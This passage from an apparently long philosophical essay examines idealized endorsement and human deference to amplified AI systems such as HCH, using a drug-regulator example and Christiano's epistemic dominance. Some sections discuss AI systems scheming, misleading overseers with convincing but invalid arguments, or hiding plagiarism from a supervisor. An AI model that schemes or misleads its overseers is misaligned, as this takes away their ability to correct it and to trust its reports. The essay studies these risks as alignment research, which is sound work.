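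In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the adviser model, in which the adviser is a more rational version of the agent. She argues that the advice depends so much on the agent's actual psychology that it can only supply reasons connected with the agent's own motivation. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who ask why they should care about their extrapolated wishes. He replies that any idea they have about what to care about instead came from their own minds, and the extrapolation starts from those same minds.

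Idealization must do more than start from a person's actual mind, since brainwashing also starts there. Shemmer proposes a stricter condition, that the ideal self should give only advice that somebody could justify to the actual self, or at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. A man about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin can in principle learn what is in the glass, and he already wants to stay alive, so his ideal self can justify telling him to put it down. If the ideal self has merely tasted vanilla ice cream and come to prefer it to chocolate, Shemmer thinks there is no comparable justification for recommending vanilla, because the new preference doesn't serve anything the man already wants.

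The reviewer's conclusion may meet this condition only in part. Her ideal self can justify the injury rate to her, and can justify the withdrawal as far as it follows from that rate and her own limit. But if the ideal reviewer has raised the limit to ten after experiences she can't explain to the actual one, the new limit is like the taste for vanilla. Shemmer regards his condition as a problem for the theory, since we ordinarily think some things would be good for us even though nobody could justify them to us in this way. The condition may help the regulator, however, because it gives the reviewer a principled reason to refuse advice that nobody can connect to her concerns.

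The reviewer also has to find out what her ideal self would advise. *Good advice and rational action* objects to Smith's model on the ground that nobody has access to the advice of their fully rational self, so people can only take advice from others. An amplified system might get around this by computing the ideal reviewer's answer and reporting it, but the actual reviewer would then need some reason to think the report was accurate.

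### When different idealizations disagree

Asking what the ideal reviewer would accept assumes that there is exactly one. Rosati and David Sobel doubted that there could be any. To choose between two very different lives, an adviser has to appreciate both from the inside. But some ways of life change what a person is able to appreciate, so living one makes it impossible to see the other as someone living it does. Norlin describes someone choosing between sympathetic attention to others and "resolute obtuseness". An adviser who could live both ways would be so adaptable that she might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

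Norlin doesn't think this proves that ideal advisers are impossible, and suggests that full information could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. That helps, but it doesn't settle the order in which she learns things. Suppose one version of the reviewer spends a year with migraine patients and then a year on a liver ward, while a second version does these in the reverse order. The first settles on a limit of ten extra injuries per 10,000 patients and the second on a limit of four, though both know the same facts and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. At eight extra injuries, the first keeps the drug and the second withdraws it.

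The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks such cases create a serious difficulty for anyone who wants an ideal self to settle what is valuable. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe recommends filling the world with intricate machinery whose point the ordinary Joe can't understand, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By construction, the ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether that process showed galaxy Joe something precious or turned him into an alien.

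Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right process. The first is to find the process that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes, but full information alone doesn't determine how to resolve conflicts between a person's values. The second is to use the process the person currently favors, but she may be undecided or may favor a process that locks in an error. The third is to use the process her ideal self would favor, which is circular. Many processes would pass this last test by producing someone who approves of them. For example, a process that turned her into a being who cared only about making paperclips might well win that being's approval.

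He concludes that idealized selves are better thought of as advisers a person can choose to trust, none of whom has final authority. Nearly all the plausible idealizations of a given person may agree on many things, and their agreement is useful even if they differ elsewhere. Both versions of the reviewer accept that the drug triples the rate of liver injury, and both would presumably reject a plan to hide the injuries from patients. They disagree only about the withdrawal, because eight lies between their limits.

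Anyone who claims that the regulator would endorse a conclusion "under ideal conditions" therefore has to specify whether she would endorse it under all reasonable idealizations, most of them, or only one. If one is enough, both "keep" and "withdraw" count as endorsed, and endorsement no longer helps her choose. If all are required, neither counts. Requiring all of them is safer when doing nothing is an option, but the regulator doesn't have that option, because the drug stays on sale and keeps injuring people while she waits.

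Yudkowsky faced this problem on a much larger scale, because he wanted an AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes agree. He uses *spread* for unpredictability in the result and *muddle* for self-contradiction. In an early version of the plan, he gave our distant extrapolated selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. For example, an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, would be a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay, he moved this rule out of the core design because it might make the first version too hard to change.

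He also accepted that the extrapolation could have several endpoints, each optimal by its own criterion, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might determine which one humanity reached. This didn't trouble him much, as long as all of them were good places to live. But someone has to judge whether they are good, and a judge who uses one endpoint's criterion will approve of that endpoint.

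### When the ideal is the system itself

HCH, which Christiano calls his best current way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, has the same problem in a purer form. He also describes versions that might be possible to build, such as HCHᴾ, in which an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In the best case, he writes, these versions would be aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH".

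On the idealized reading, the inheritance claim is that if Hugh is aligned, HCH reaches conclusions that Hugh would accept under ideal reflection. But if we define what Hugh would accept under ideal reflection as whatever HCH concludes, the claim becomes that HCH reaches the conclusions HCH reaches. That is true even if Hugh is malicious or a young child. Because it doesn't depend on Hugh being aligned, we can't use it to learn anything about what a tree of aligned people would do.

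Using HCH as an evaluator is slightly different, because "Is this a good answer to Q?" is not the same question as Q. HCH could recommend withdrawing the drug and then, when asked about that recommendation, find fault with it. An evaluation by HCH can therefore reveal inconsistency, but it would miss a consistent falsehood and might miss a persuasive error that affects both answers.

The comparison with HCH is more informative for systems that somebody could build, because HCHᴾ can differ from HCH if P predicts badly. Christiano says it is unclear whether the buildable versions would still reflect the person's judgment. He sees a tension, since a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve her interests. Showing that HCHᴾ comes close to HCH would be an achievement, but it would be a reason to trust HCHᴾ only if HCH were worth approximating, which the definition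 of HCH doesn't establish.

### Ways out of the circle

A defender could accept the definition and say that what is good for Hugh simply is whatever HCH concludes. This resembles Lewis's theory, with HCH as the ideal condition. This position about values is coherent, but it makes the inheritance claim true by stipulation and leaves open the hard question of why Hugh should care what HCH concludes. It also needs a rule for choosing between fixed points. And it can't apply to the injury rate, since no definition of enlightened judgment changes how many patients were injured.

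A better reply treats HCH as a proposed account of enlightened judgment, which could turn out to be wrong when tested against what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. The four-year-old is one apparent counterexample. Another comes from an argument about debate by the alignment researcher Joe Collman. Suppose Hugh is altruistic and somebody asks him an unimportant question. He may decide that using his answer to describe a cure for some cancer would do more good. The answer might be admirable, but it isn't an enlightened judgment about the question.

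Even a successful account of the concept would leave open how well HCH matches a person who actually thinks for a very long time. In the discussion of HCH, cousin_it asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that a somewhat strengthened version could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. They could disagree about this only because both had some idea of successful thinking that didn't depend on what the tree produced.

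This suggests that the most promising solution is to specify the ideal without mentioning the system. In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Tiberius ties correct judgments about our reasons for action to the results of a process that we can follow and that we care about for practical reasons. The drug review allows a similar process that doesn't depend on the amplified system. At four reports a day, one person could read all 400 reports in 100 working days, or about five months. The regulator could pay the real reviewer to do this, let her talk to patients with migraine and patients with liver damage, have colleagues argue both sides, and then ask for her recommendation.

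The system's conclusion can now fail the test. As in the test with planted errors, finding no mismatches across 30 drugs would suggest that mismatches are fairly rare. That would be evidence for the inheritance claim on the idealized reading, at least for drug reviews of this size. The work would take about 12 reviewer-years, but 30 reviewers could finish it in five months. Each reviewer would be compared with a system built from copies of herself.

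Five months of careful work is still far from ideal conditions, and the regulator has to choose the conditions herself, so Carlsmith's worries apply to her choice. The test also becomes impractical as the system grows. A person could perhaps spend five and a half years checking one tree of 11,111 nodes, but not three million years checking a larger one. For the largest systems, the regulator would have to assume that a match on small problems also holds on big ones.

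Yudkowsky considers a simpler check, a Last Judge who looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers yes or no. This avoids the circularity because the judge is an actual person, but it leaves the final decision to someone with ordinary human limits. Yudkowsky worries about giving the past a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, including some of its greatest improvements. A reviewer who vetoed every conclusion that shocked her would lose much of what idealization was meant to add.

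If the five-month reviewer and the system disagree, the regulator shouldn't assume that the reviewer is right. She may have grown tired, or become attached to a drug that helped the patients she met. The regulator can look for the cause of the disagreement. Perhaps the reviewer remembered reports from the first month, and so noticed in the third that nearly all the injured patients were taking the same painkiller. A copy with only four reports would have had little chance of seeing that pattern. Unless another copy thought to ask about other medicines, the system would have missed it, even if all its components meant well.

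## Trusting the system without agreeing with it

No one can check a tree that would take three million years to read, but people rely on many things they can't check. They take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand and fly in aircraft they couldn't inspect. The reviewer could defer to the amplified system in the same way, endorsing the process and therefore whatever it concludes.

Deference is attractive because a human component can give it once, before the system runs, and it covers conclusions she would never have predicted and arguments she could never read. On Monday she might approve the plan for the drug review, expecting the system to clear the drug. If on Tuesday the system recommends withdrawing the drug instead, her reasons for trusting the plan still apply. How far she should accept the recommendation depends on what she trusts about the plan.

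### What the system knows and how well it reasons

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes complete deference to a weather forecaster. If the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does the listener. Writing P for the listener's probabilities and P′ for the forecaster's, this means that for any claim H about the weather:

P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H)

Elga's word for such an adviser is "expert". The listener trusts the forecaster's information, believing that she knows everything relevant that the listener knows and more. The listener also trusts her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and misread it. A sober one may not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The cloud-seeder should then ask what the forecaster would say if she knew about the seeding:

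P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the listener's extra information, and Elga calls an adviser of this kind a "guru".

In the drug review, X can contain something even though an exact copy of the reviewer starts with everything the reviewer knows, because knowledge can be present in the tree without anyone using it. Suppose the reviewer knows that one manufacturer's doctors often record liver injury as abdominal pain. The copy who adds up the totals knows this too, but she never sees the forms. If the copies who did see them weren't thinking about it, the reviewer should treat the system as a guru and ask what it would conclude after a recount.

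Her copies share her mistakes, so trusting the system's judgment is harder than it may look, even though it is her own judgment many times over. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) warns of "epistemic laundering", in which someone judges irrationally, finds that a peer has made the same irrational judgment, and takes their agreement as a reason to keep the judgment.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster is confident of snow, he will expect snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. This is a problem for amplification, because the most valuable conclusions of a very capable system might seem just as absurd to its components. A tripled injury rate doesn't seem absurd, but if the system recommended adding the drug to the water supply, the reviewer should suspect a fault in the system, even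 though a better-informed version of her might conceivably agree with it.

### Letting the system decide

Someone can also defer to an adviser without copying the adviser's probabilities. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from advisers who are "modest", meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

One of their examples applies to the drug. Suppose that a careful review of the evidence would give harm a probability of 0.7 if the drug is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless. Even a careful reviewer can't be sure that she has been careful, so she never reaches certainty. Somebody then tells her that a careful review would give 0.7. She knows that this happens only when the drug is harmful, so she should be certain of harm. Under Elga's expert formula, which philosophers call Reflection, she should instead give harm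 a probability of 0.7.

Under New Reflection, a popular repair, she adopts the opinion the adviser would have after learning that its opinion is the one that deserves deference. That gives the right answer here, but it also permits deference to an adviser who is always wrong. Suppose a review gives harm a probability of 0.2 when the drug is harmful and 0.8 when it is harmless. Once the reviewer's and the review's probabilities are both updated on which of these answers the review gave, they agree about the drug, so New Reflection's condition is met. Yet even-money bets based on the review's stated probabilities would always lose.

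Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an adviser means preferring to make any decision with the adviser's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call *total trust*. For any quantity, if the reviewer learns that the adviser's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t. A reviewer who starts with a 0.5 probability of harm can totally trust the careful review. If she learns that its probability of harm is at least 0.7, she raises hers to 1, and if she learns only that it is at least 0.4, which she already knew, she stays at 0.5. She cannot totally trust the perverse review, because learning that its probability is at least 0.8 would lead her to lower hers to 0.

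Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It can be limited to certain questions. People defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, the regulator might defer to the system about injury counts but not about how to respond to them.

### Epistemic dominance

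Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, sets a stricter condition, which he calls epistemic dominance. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, dominates another, 𝔼², from the point of view of a third, 𝔼, if the following equation holds whatever bounded quantity X and "nice" property Φ one puts into it:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Each 𝔼 stands for somebody's best estimates of every quantity. In the drug review, 𝔼 holds the reviewer's estimates, 𝔼¹ the system's, and 𝔼² those of a copy working alone. X is whatever they are estimating, and "bounded" means it can't be arbitrarily large. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an estimate of X is a probability. The vertical bar means "given". Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is information about the two sets of estimates, for example that they differ by more than 0.5 on some question. "Nice" means roughly that the information is simple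 to state and depends on finitely many estimates, known to limited precision.

The left side is therefore the reviewer's estimate of X after she learns Φ, and the right side is what she then expects the system's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, her own estimate is her best guess at the system's estimate, whatever she learns about the system and the copy.

Let X be 1 if the drug at least doubles the rate of serious liver injury. Suppose the system gives this a probability of 0.9, the lone copy gives it 0.3, and the reviewer learns both numbers. The right side is 0.9, so the left side, her own estimate, must also be 0.9. Averaging the two numbers to get 0.6 would violate the definition. If she learns only the copy's 0.3, she uses it only as evidence about the system's answer. Suppose she then thinks there is a 60% chance that the system's answer is 0.9 and a 40% chance that it is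 0.1. Her estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Philosophers would say that the system's estimate *screens off* the copy's. Weatherson illustrates screening with a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. Once the detective knows the suspect was there, the prints add nothing to the case. The system's estimate seems to screen off the copy's if the 400 reports that the system counted include the copy's four. But Weatherson denies that a judgment always screens off the evidence behind it, even for the person who made the judgment. So a reviewer with good evidence of her own needs a reason to think that the system's number already reflects it.

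Christiano's condition doesn't make an exception for her. A reader commenting on an issue of the Alignment Newsletter about this work asked whether people have to give up their own beliefs only when they are among the reasoners the system is supposed to outdo. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, replied that they have to in any case. But the definition doesn't cover what she should do if she learns the opinion of a third party, such as the manufacturer's chief chemist.

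Dominance has the same trouble with modesty as Reflection does, because it requires the reviewer to match the system's estimate. If she learns that the careful review's answer is close to 0.7, she should be certain of harm, so her estimate should not match the review's. Christiano says that the definition becomes tricky when X is related to the behavior of 𝔼¹ or 𝔼², as it is here, and that he isn't sure the property is exactly right. Total trust looks like the better condition for a system that can doubt its own answers.

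Dominance captures the idea that the reviewer is endorsing a process. Two programs could report identical estimates, one because it had analyzed 400 reports and the other because somebody had typed in 0.9. Christiano's definition lets her trust the first program and not the second.

### Knowing whatever a simpler program knows

A system that deserved deference on every question would have to know at least as much as any simpler reasoner it might compete with or supervise. Christiano calls this property ascription universality. He writes A[C] for a question-answering system whose resources depend on the complexity of some program C. A[C]'s beliefs are the answers it gives. C may not answer questions, so somebody has to infer its beliefs from its behavior. For example, one might infer from a chess program's move that it believes Black wins a certain line of play. The family of systems A is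 ascription universal if, for every program C, A[C] epistemically dominates all the beliefs anyone could reasonably ascribe to C.

The word "reasonably" is the least precise part of the definition. The method of ascribing beliefs isn't supposed to do the difficult reasoning itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't believe Fermat's Last Theorem.

Universality would help people supervise AI. An AI asked to write a novel might plagiarize an obscure book its overseer has never seen, but a universal overseer would know about the plagiarism because the AI does. In the newsletter's general argument, the overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be, and the AI always picks the action with the higher reward. If the AI picks one action over another, the overseer must expect that action to be better, and so must anyone who trusts the overseer's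 beliefs above their own and the AI's.

No reasoner could meet a simpler standard that left out point of view and required it to be more accurate than C about every quantity, because even a true fact pushes some estimates in the wrong direction. A reviewer who learns that a patient drinks heavily will think liver injury more likely, and if his liver is fine, her estimate becomes less accurate. Christiano would rather compare what A[C] and C know, but he says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he asks whom a particular judge would trust.

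As a result, the same system can be universal for one person and not for another. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. This also complicates a common safety measure, which is to show the human only short, simple inputs that are unlikely to manipulate her. She then can't apply any know-how that requires longer inputs, so the system isn't universal from the point of view of anyone who has that know-how. A developer could judge the system from a more limited point of view, but deciding whether that view is good enough risks begging the question.

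Christiano regards this relativity as an artifact of his definition. He hopes a better definition will avoid it, probably by tackling justified belief directly, though he notes that philosophers have long worked on that without getting as far as he needs. For now, he thinks the subjective version is good enough. People worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and if they trust A[C] in this sense, they don't expect C to trick it.

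That is reassuring only if the trust has a good cause. According to the newsletter, the definition doesn't exclude a system whose arguments are convincing but invalid. A reviewer persuaded by such a system could satisfy the equation perfectly.

### Going along with a conclusion that still seems wrong

The drug may still look safe to the reviewer after she moves to 0.9. *Six Roles for Inclination* calls this an *inclination*, the judgment a person makes from the problem alone, setting aside what other people think. Its example is Ash, who plays on a five-person logic team. Each player votes for one of two answers, and the team scores if the majority is right. Ash works out that the answer is p, then glimpses the answer sheet of Violet, the team's star, who has the opposite answer. Ash now thinks Violet is probably right, but she still has an inclination toward p, because p still seems right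 to her and she can't find a mistake in her reasoning. Jurors do something similar when a judge tells them to disregard a video. They can reach a verdict without it and privately believe something else.

Ash helps the team more by voting for the answer she was inclined toward than by voting for her considered opinion, which is to agree with Violet. Suppose Violet is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The team is then right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for her own answer, but only 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet.

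The same holds for an amplified system. A copy of the reviewer who finds no injuries in her four reports has to write "none", even if she has heard that the other copies are finding plenty and expects the system to conclude that the drug is harmful. If each copy adjusted her count toward the total she expected, the total would mostly reflect the first few counts. Components should therefore defer to the system's conclusion only if each of them reported what it found, without adjusting for the conclusion it expected.

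Groups sometimes also need their members to act on a conclusion they don't believe. In the discursive dilemma example, three copies voted on three premises, and the results committed them to a withdrawal that all three opposed. Philip Pettit argues that a group has to accept such results to be consistent over time, and that its members have to act on them in the group's name even while rejecting them as individuals. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance explains how they can do this honestly. People can choose what to take as a premise, even though they can't choose what they believe. A copy who believes the drug should stay on sale can accept the withdrawal as the panel's position and draft the letter to doctors, much as a government minister defends a policy she argued against in private.

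This copy may think the withdrawal is just as mistaken as before, but go along with it because she agreed to the procedure. If so, she hasn't deferred to the system's opinion, whereas the reviewer who moved to 0.9 adopted it as her own. Both might sign the same order, but only the reviewer would be expressing a belief that the drug is dangerous.

### Theorems that nobody has followed

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that experts depend on one another much as laypeople depend on experts. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence for it alone. He concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think others have the evidence for it, even if she could never assess that evidence herself.

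Even in mathematics, where a reader can in principle check every step of a proof, no researcher can personally verify everything. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". One remedy is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had some lingering doubts about a proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. The team did so without fully understanding the proof.

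On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean code, which is probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Written versions ran to over 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

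Mathematicians who accept the theorem are therefore endorsing four claims, not an argument they have followed. They are endorsing that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the code proves this statement and not another, and that the proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in the checker. These claims correspond to questions Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

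The evidence for all four is strong. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rested on just three standard axioms. One independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on Claude's judgment, and other people ran them too.

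In Elga's terms, mathematicians don't have to defer to Claude's information or its judgment, because they could accept the same file from a known liar. Their trust is also much narrower than epistemic dominance, since relying on the checkers for this theorem gives them no reason to adopt Claude's views on anything else.

The checkers can't settle whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed and false.

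A Lean expert would spot this mistake at a glance, but longer statements are harder to judge. Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library to see exactly what the company Axiom proved when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, but there could still be a proof if a mistake had made the statement trivially true, for example by including a condition that no group can meet.

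Sometimes a paper's Lean code proves a true and interesting result that isn't the advertised one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have deferred to a check that nobody had made.

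The drug regulator would have the same problem. A program could confirm that the copies' counts add up to 120 and 40, but it couldn't check whether "serious liver injury" meant what she intended. A definition that left out patients who recovered in hospital might halve both numbers without producing any error.

Some mathematicians want more than a correct statement and a valid proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians learn by trying to disprove a claim and correcting their mental pictures when they fail, and that a certificate doesn't teach them this way. He is right about that, but "authority" seems a little unfair as a description of a checker that anyone can run and whose code anyone can read, although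 few people will do either. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to digesting existing proofs.

### Deferring about values

A proof checker can't settle how many liver injuries are worth accepting to relieve migraines. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, nevertheless thinks people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. The blogger argues that evolution didn't select people for goodness, while developers can directly try to make AI systems virtuous. AI systems could also become much more intelligent than people and decide much faster. Moral mistakes, the blogger argues, could do enormous harm. Some philosophers think that adding any happy life makes the world better, and others think this is true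 only if the life is happy enough. The best possible world on the first view might be bad on the second. People haven't resolved such questions, and even if they did, they might not act on the answers.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to change their values in response to reasons, coherent over time, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They should also have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

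One objection is that such systems might pursue something people would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that on many philosophical views, value is whatever people would want after ideal reflection, which gives them a reason to want it now. If there are no moral facts, the systems could act on a compromise between the theories that people would hold after reflection. In both cases, the argument for deference relies on idealized endorsement, so it also has the problem of deciding which reflective self counts. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which present human values govern the nearby part of space and the systems pursue the good further away.

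Philosophers wary of moral deference have a different complaint. Alison Hills argues that moral testimony can give someone knowledge without understanding. A woman who stops eating meat only because a friend told her it was wrong may be right, but she doesn't understand why, and Hills thinks this gives her action less moral worth. The regulator's patients might reply that they care whether the decision about their drug is right, not how much credit the regulator deserves. But the lack of understanding also causes practical problems. If the reviewer raises her limit from five extra injuries per 10,000 patients to ten only because the system told her to, she won't know whether to raise it for an epilepsy drug and would have to ask the system again every time.

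It is also hard to know which moral advisers are reliable, as Sarah McGrath has argued. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no equally independent record of which moral judgments were correct, so people tend to rate moral advisers by how much the advisers agree with them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems that sometimes hold moral views no human holds, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans at philosophy. The philosophers would have to distinguish moral discoveries from well-argued mistakes using only the standards they already have. This seems to me the most serious objection, because without a track record the reviewer can't show that her deference rests on more than an impression that the system is reliable.

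The reviewer could avoid part of the difficulty by deferring to the system about a different question. The system can estimate the right limit only if there is one, so she could instead ask it to predict the limit she would set after five months with patients. That question has an answer whether or not there are moral facts, and the regulator can test the system's predictions by paying some reviewers to spend the five months. She would then be deferring to a prediction about herself, and would still have to decide whether to be bound by it.

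Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more cautious about values, although it considers handing over a great deal. By deference it means having AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. It expects avoiding deference to become increasingly impractical, but says that rushing it would pose huge risks. The systems must not be scheming against people, and must be aligned and competent even on messy, conceptually confusing work that humans can't check. They must also be wise enough to form good opinions where feedback is poor or absent, and remain open to correction by some group of humans, who keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

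None of these conditions requires people to agree with the systems' conclusions or follow their reasoning, and the first systems don't have to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which systems that start out good enough make their successors more aligned and wiser. The author thinks such systems would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. To make a good start more likely, the author would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

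Leaving decisions about values to humans may be harder than it sounds. Redwood Research would let the systems decide when to push ahead with more capable AI and when to spend time on safety. To decide that, the systems would have to weigh one kind of risk against another on behalf of everyone affected, as the reviewer does when she sets her limit on liver injuries.

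## Whether alignment can pass through components that do not understand the conclusion

Deferring to a system whose reasoning nobody has followed would be easier to justify if its components' good intentions carried over to everything it does. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. He argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that an agent's alignment applies to things the agent understands, so if a system understands something that none of its components do, their alignment has no obvious way to affect what the system does with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published the critique with Christiano's replies.

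### The person in the room

The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who receives notes in Chinese, follows a rulebook for arranging symbols, and sends out fluent Chinese replies. The person understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that the room as a whole doesn't either, because none of its parts do. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though nothing inside it does. Someone who thinks a system is aligned because its parts are aligned makes the reverse of Searle's mistake, by assuming that the whole must have what its parts have.

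Yudkowsky adds that if the room can understand Chinese without the person's help, the person is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". Suppose the person receives a note asking for the room's dinner order and, by following the rulebook, writes an order for fish. Even if the person hates fish, this doesn't affect the order, because they don't know that they are ordering dinner.

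Christiano once described a large amplified system to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not unfair. Yudkowsky argues that letting good people break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

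### Calculus in a day

Yudkowsky's test case is a system of agents who know only arithmetic. Each agent is clever enough to learn algebra in a day, but runs for only a day. He asks how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives. He chose this method because he knows of no everyday analogy that explains it well enough to build anything with. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but the rest requires calculus. He suspects the agents could succeed only by running a program they don't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

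Christiano had posed much the same problem in 2016. Copies of a person who has never met calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and each copy has one day. There may be no way to teach a copy the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly, and Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

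Christiano's later answer was that people can divide up anything they can formalize. For example, suppose the system needs the slope of the curve y = x². One copy who has just learned algebra receives the expression ((x + h)² − x²) / h and simplifies it to 2x + h. Another follows an instruction to delete any term containing h, and returns 2x. The answer is right, and neither copy needs to know what a slope is. In his view, intuition mostly helps people reach conclusions faster than they would through formal steps. But he conceded that if the copies are only manipulating symbols, it is unclear how they could tell whether a theory is just making predictions or doing something harmful.

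How long each component runs may matter more than how many there are. In the LessWrong comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one participant thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could probably replace one scientist working for a year. They doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, unless they became "human transistors". The ten-minute runs add up to more than 40,000 forty-hour weeks, but each scientist would have to stop before catching up on what others had found. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two absorbing that work and then add to it.

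Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split up tasks like Yudkowsky's without acting as transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When someone asked two years later whether these had appeared, he said he didn't think so. He reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but said it was "much slower than I had hoped".

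The research organization Ought tested the same idea with people, under the name factored cognition. A later critic says the experiment didn't work at all, and offers a theoretical reason. Some computations have to happen in sequence, and adding people who work in parallel won't speed them up much unless the number of people grows exponentially. If the people work one after another, everything each of them learns has to fit into a message to the next.

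Splitting does work for some tasks, as the recursive language models showed on OOLONG-Pairs. But a single run could understand each piece of that task, so the result has little bearing on Yudkowsky's case. Today's language models also already know calculus, so his example is less pressing for systems built from them. The same problem would arise with any new concept that the system needs but no single run can learn.

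### Adding capability without harmful pressure

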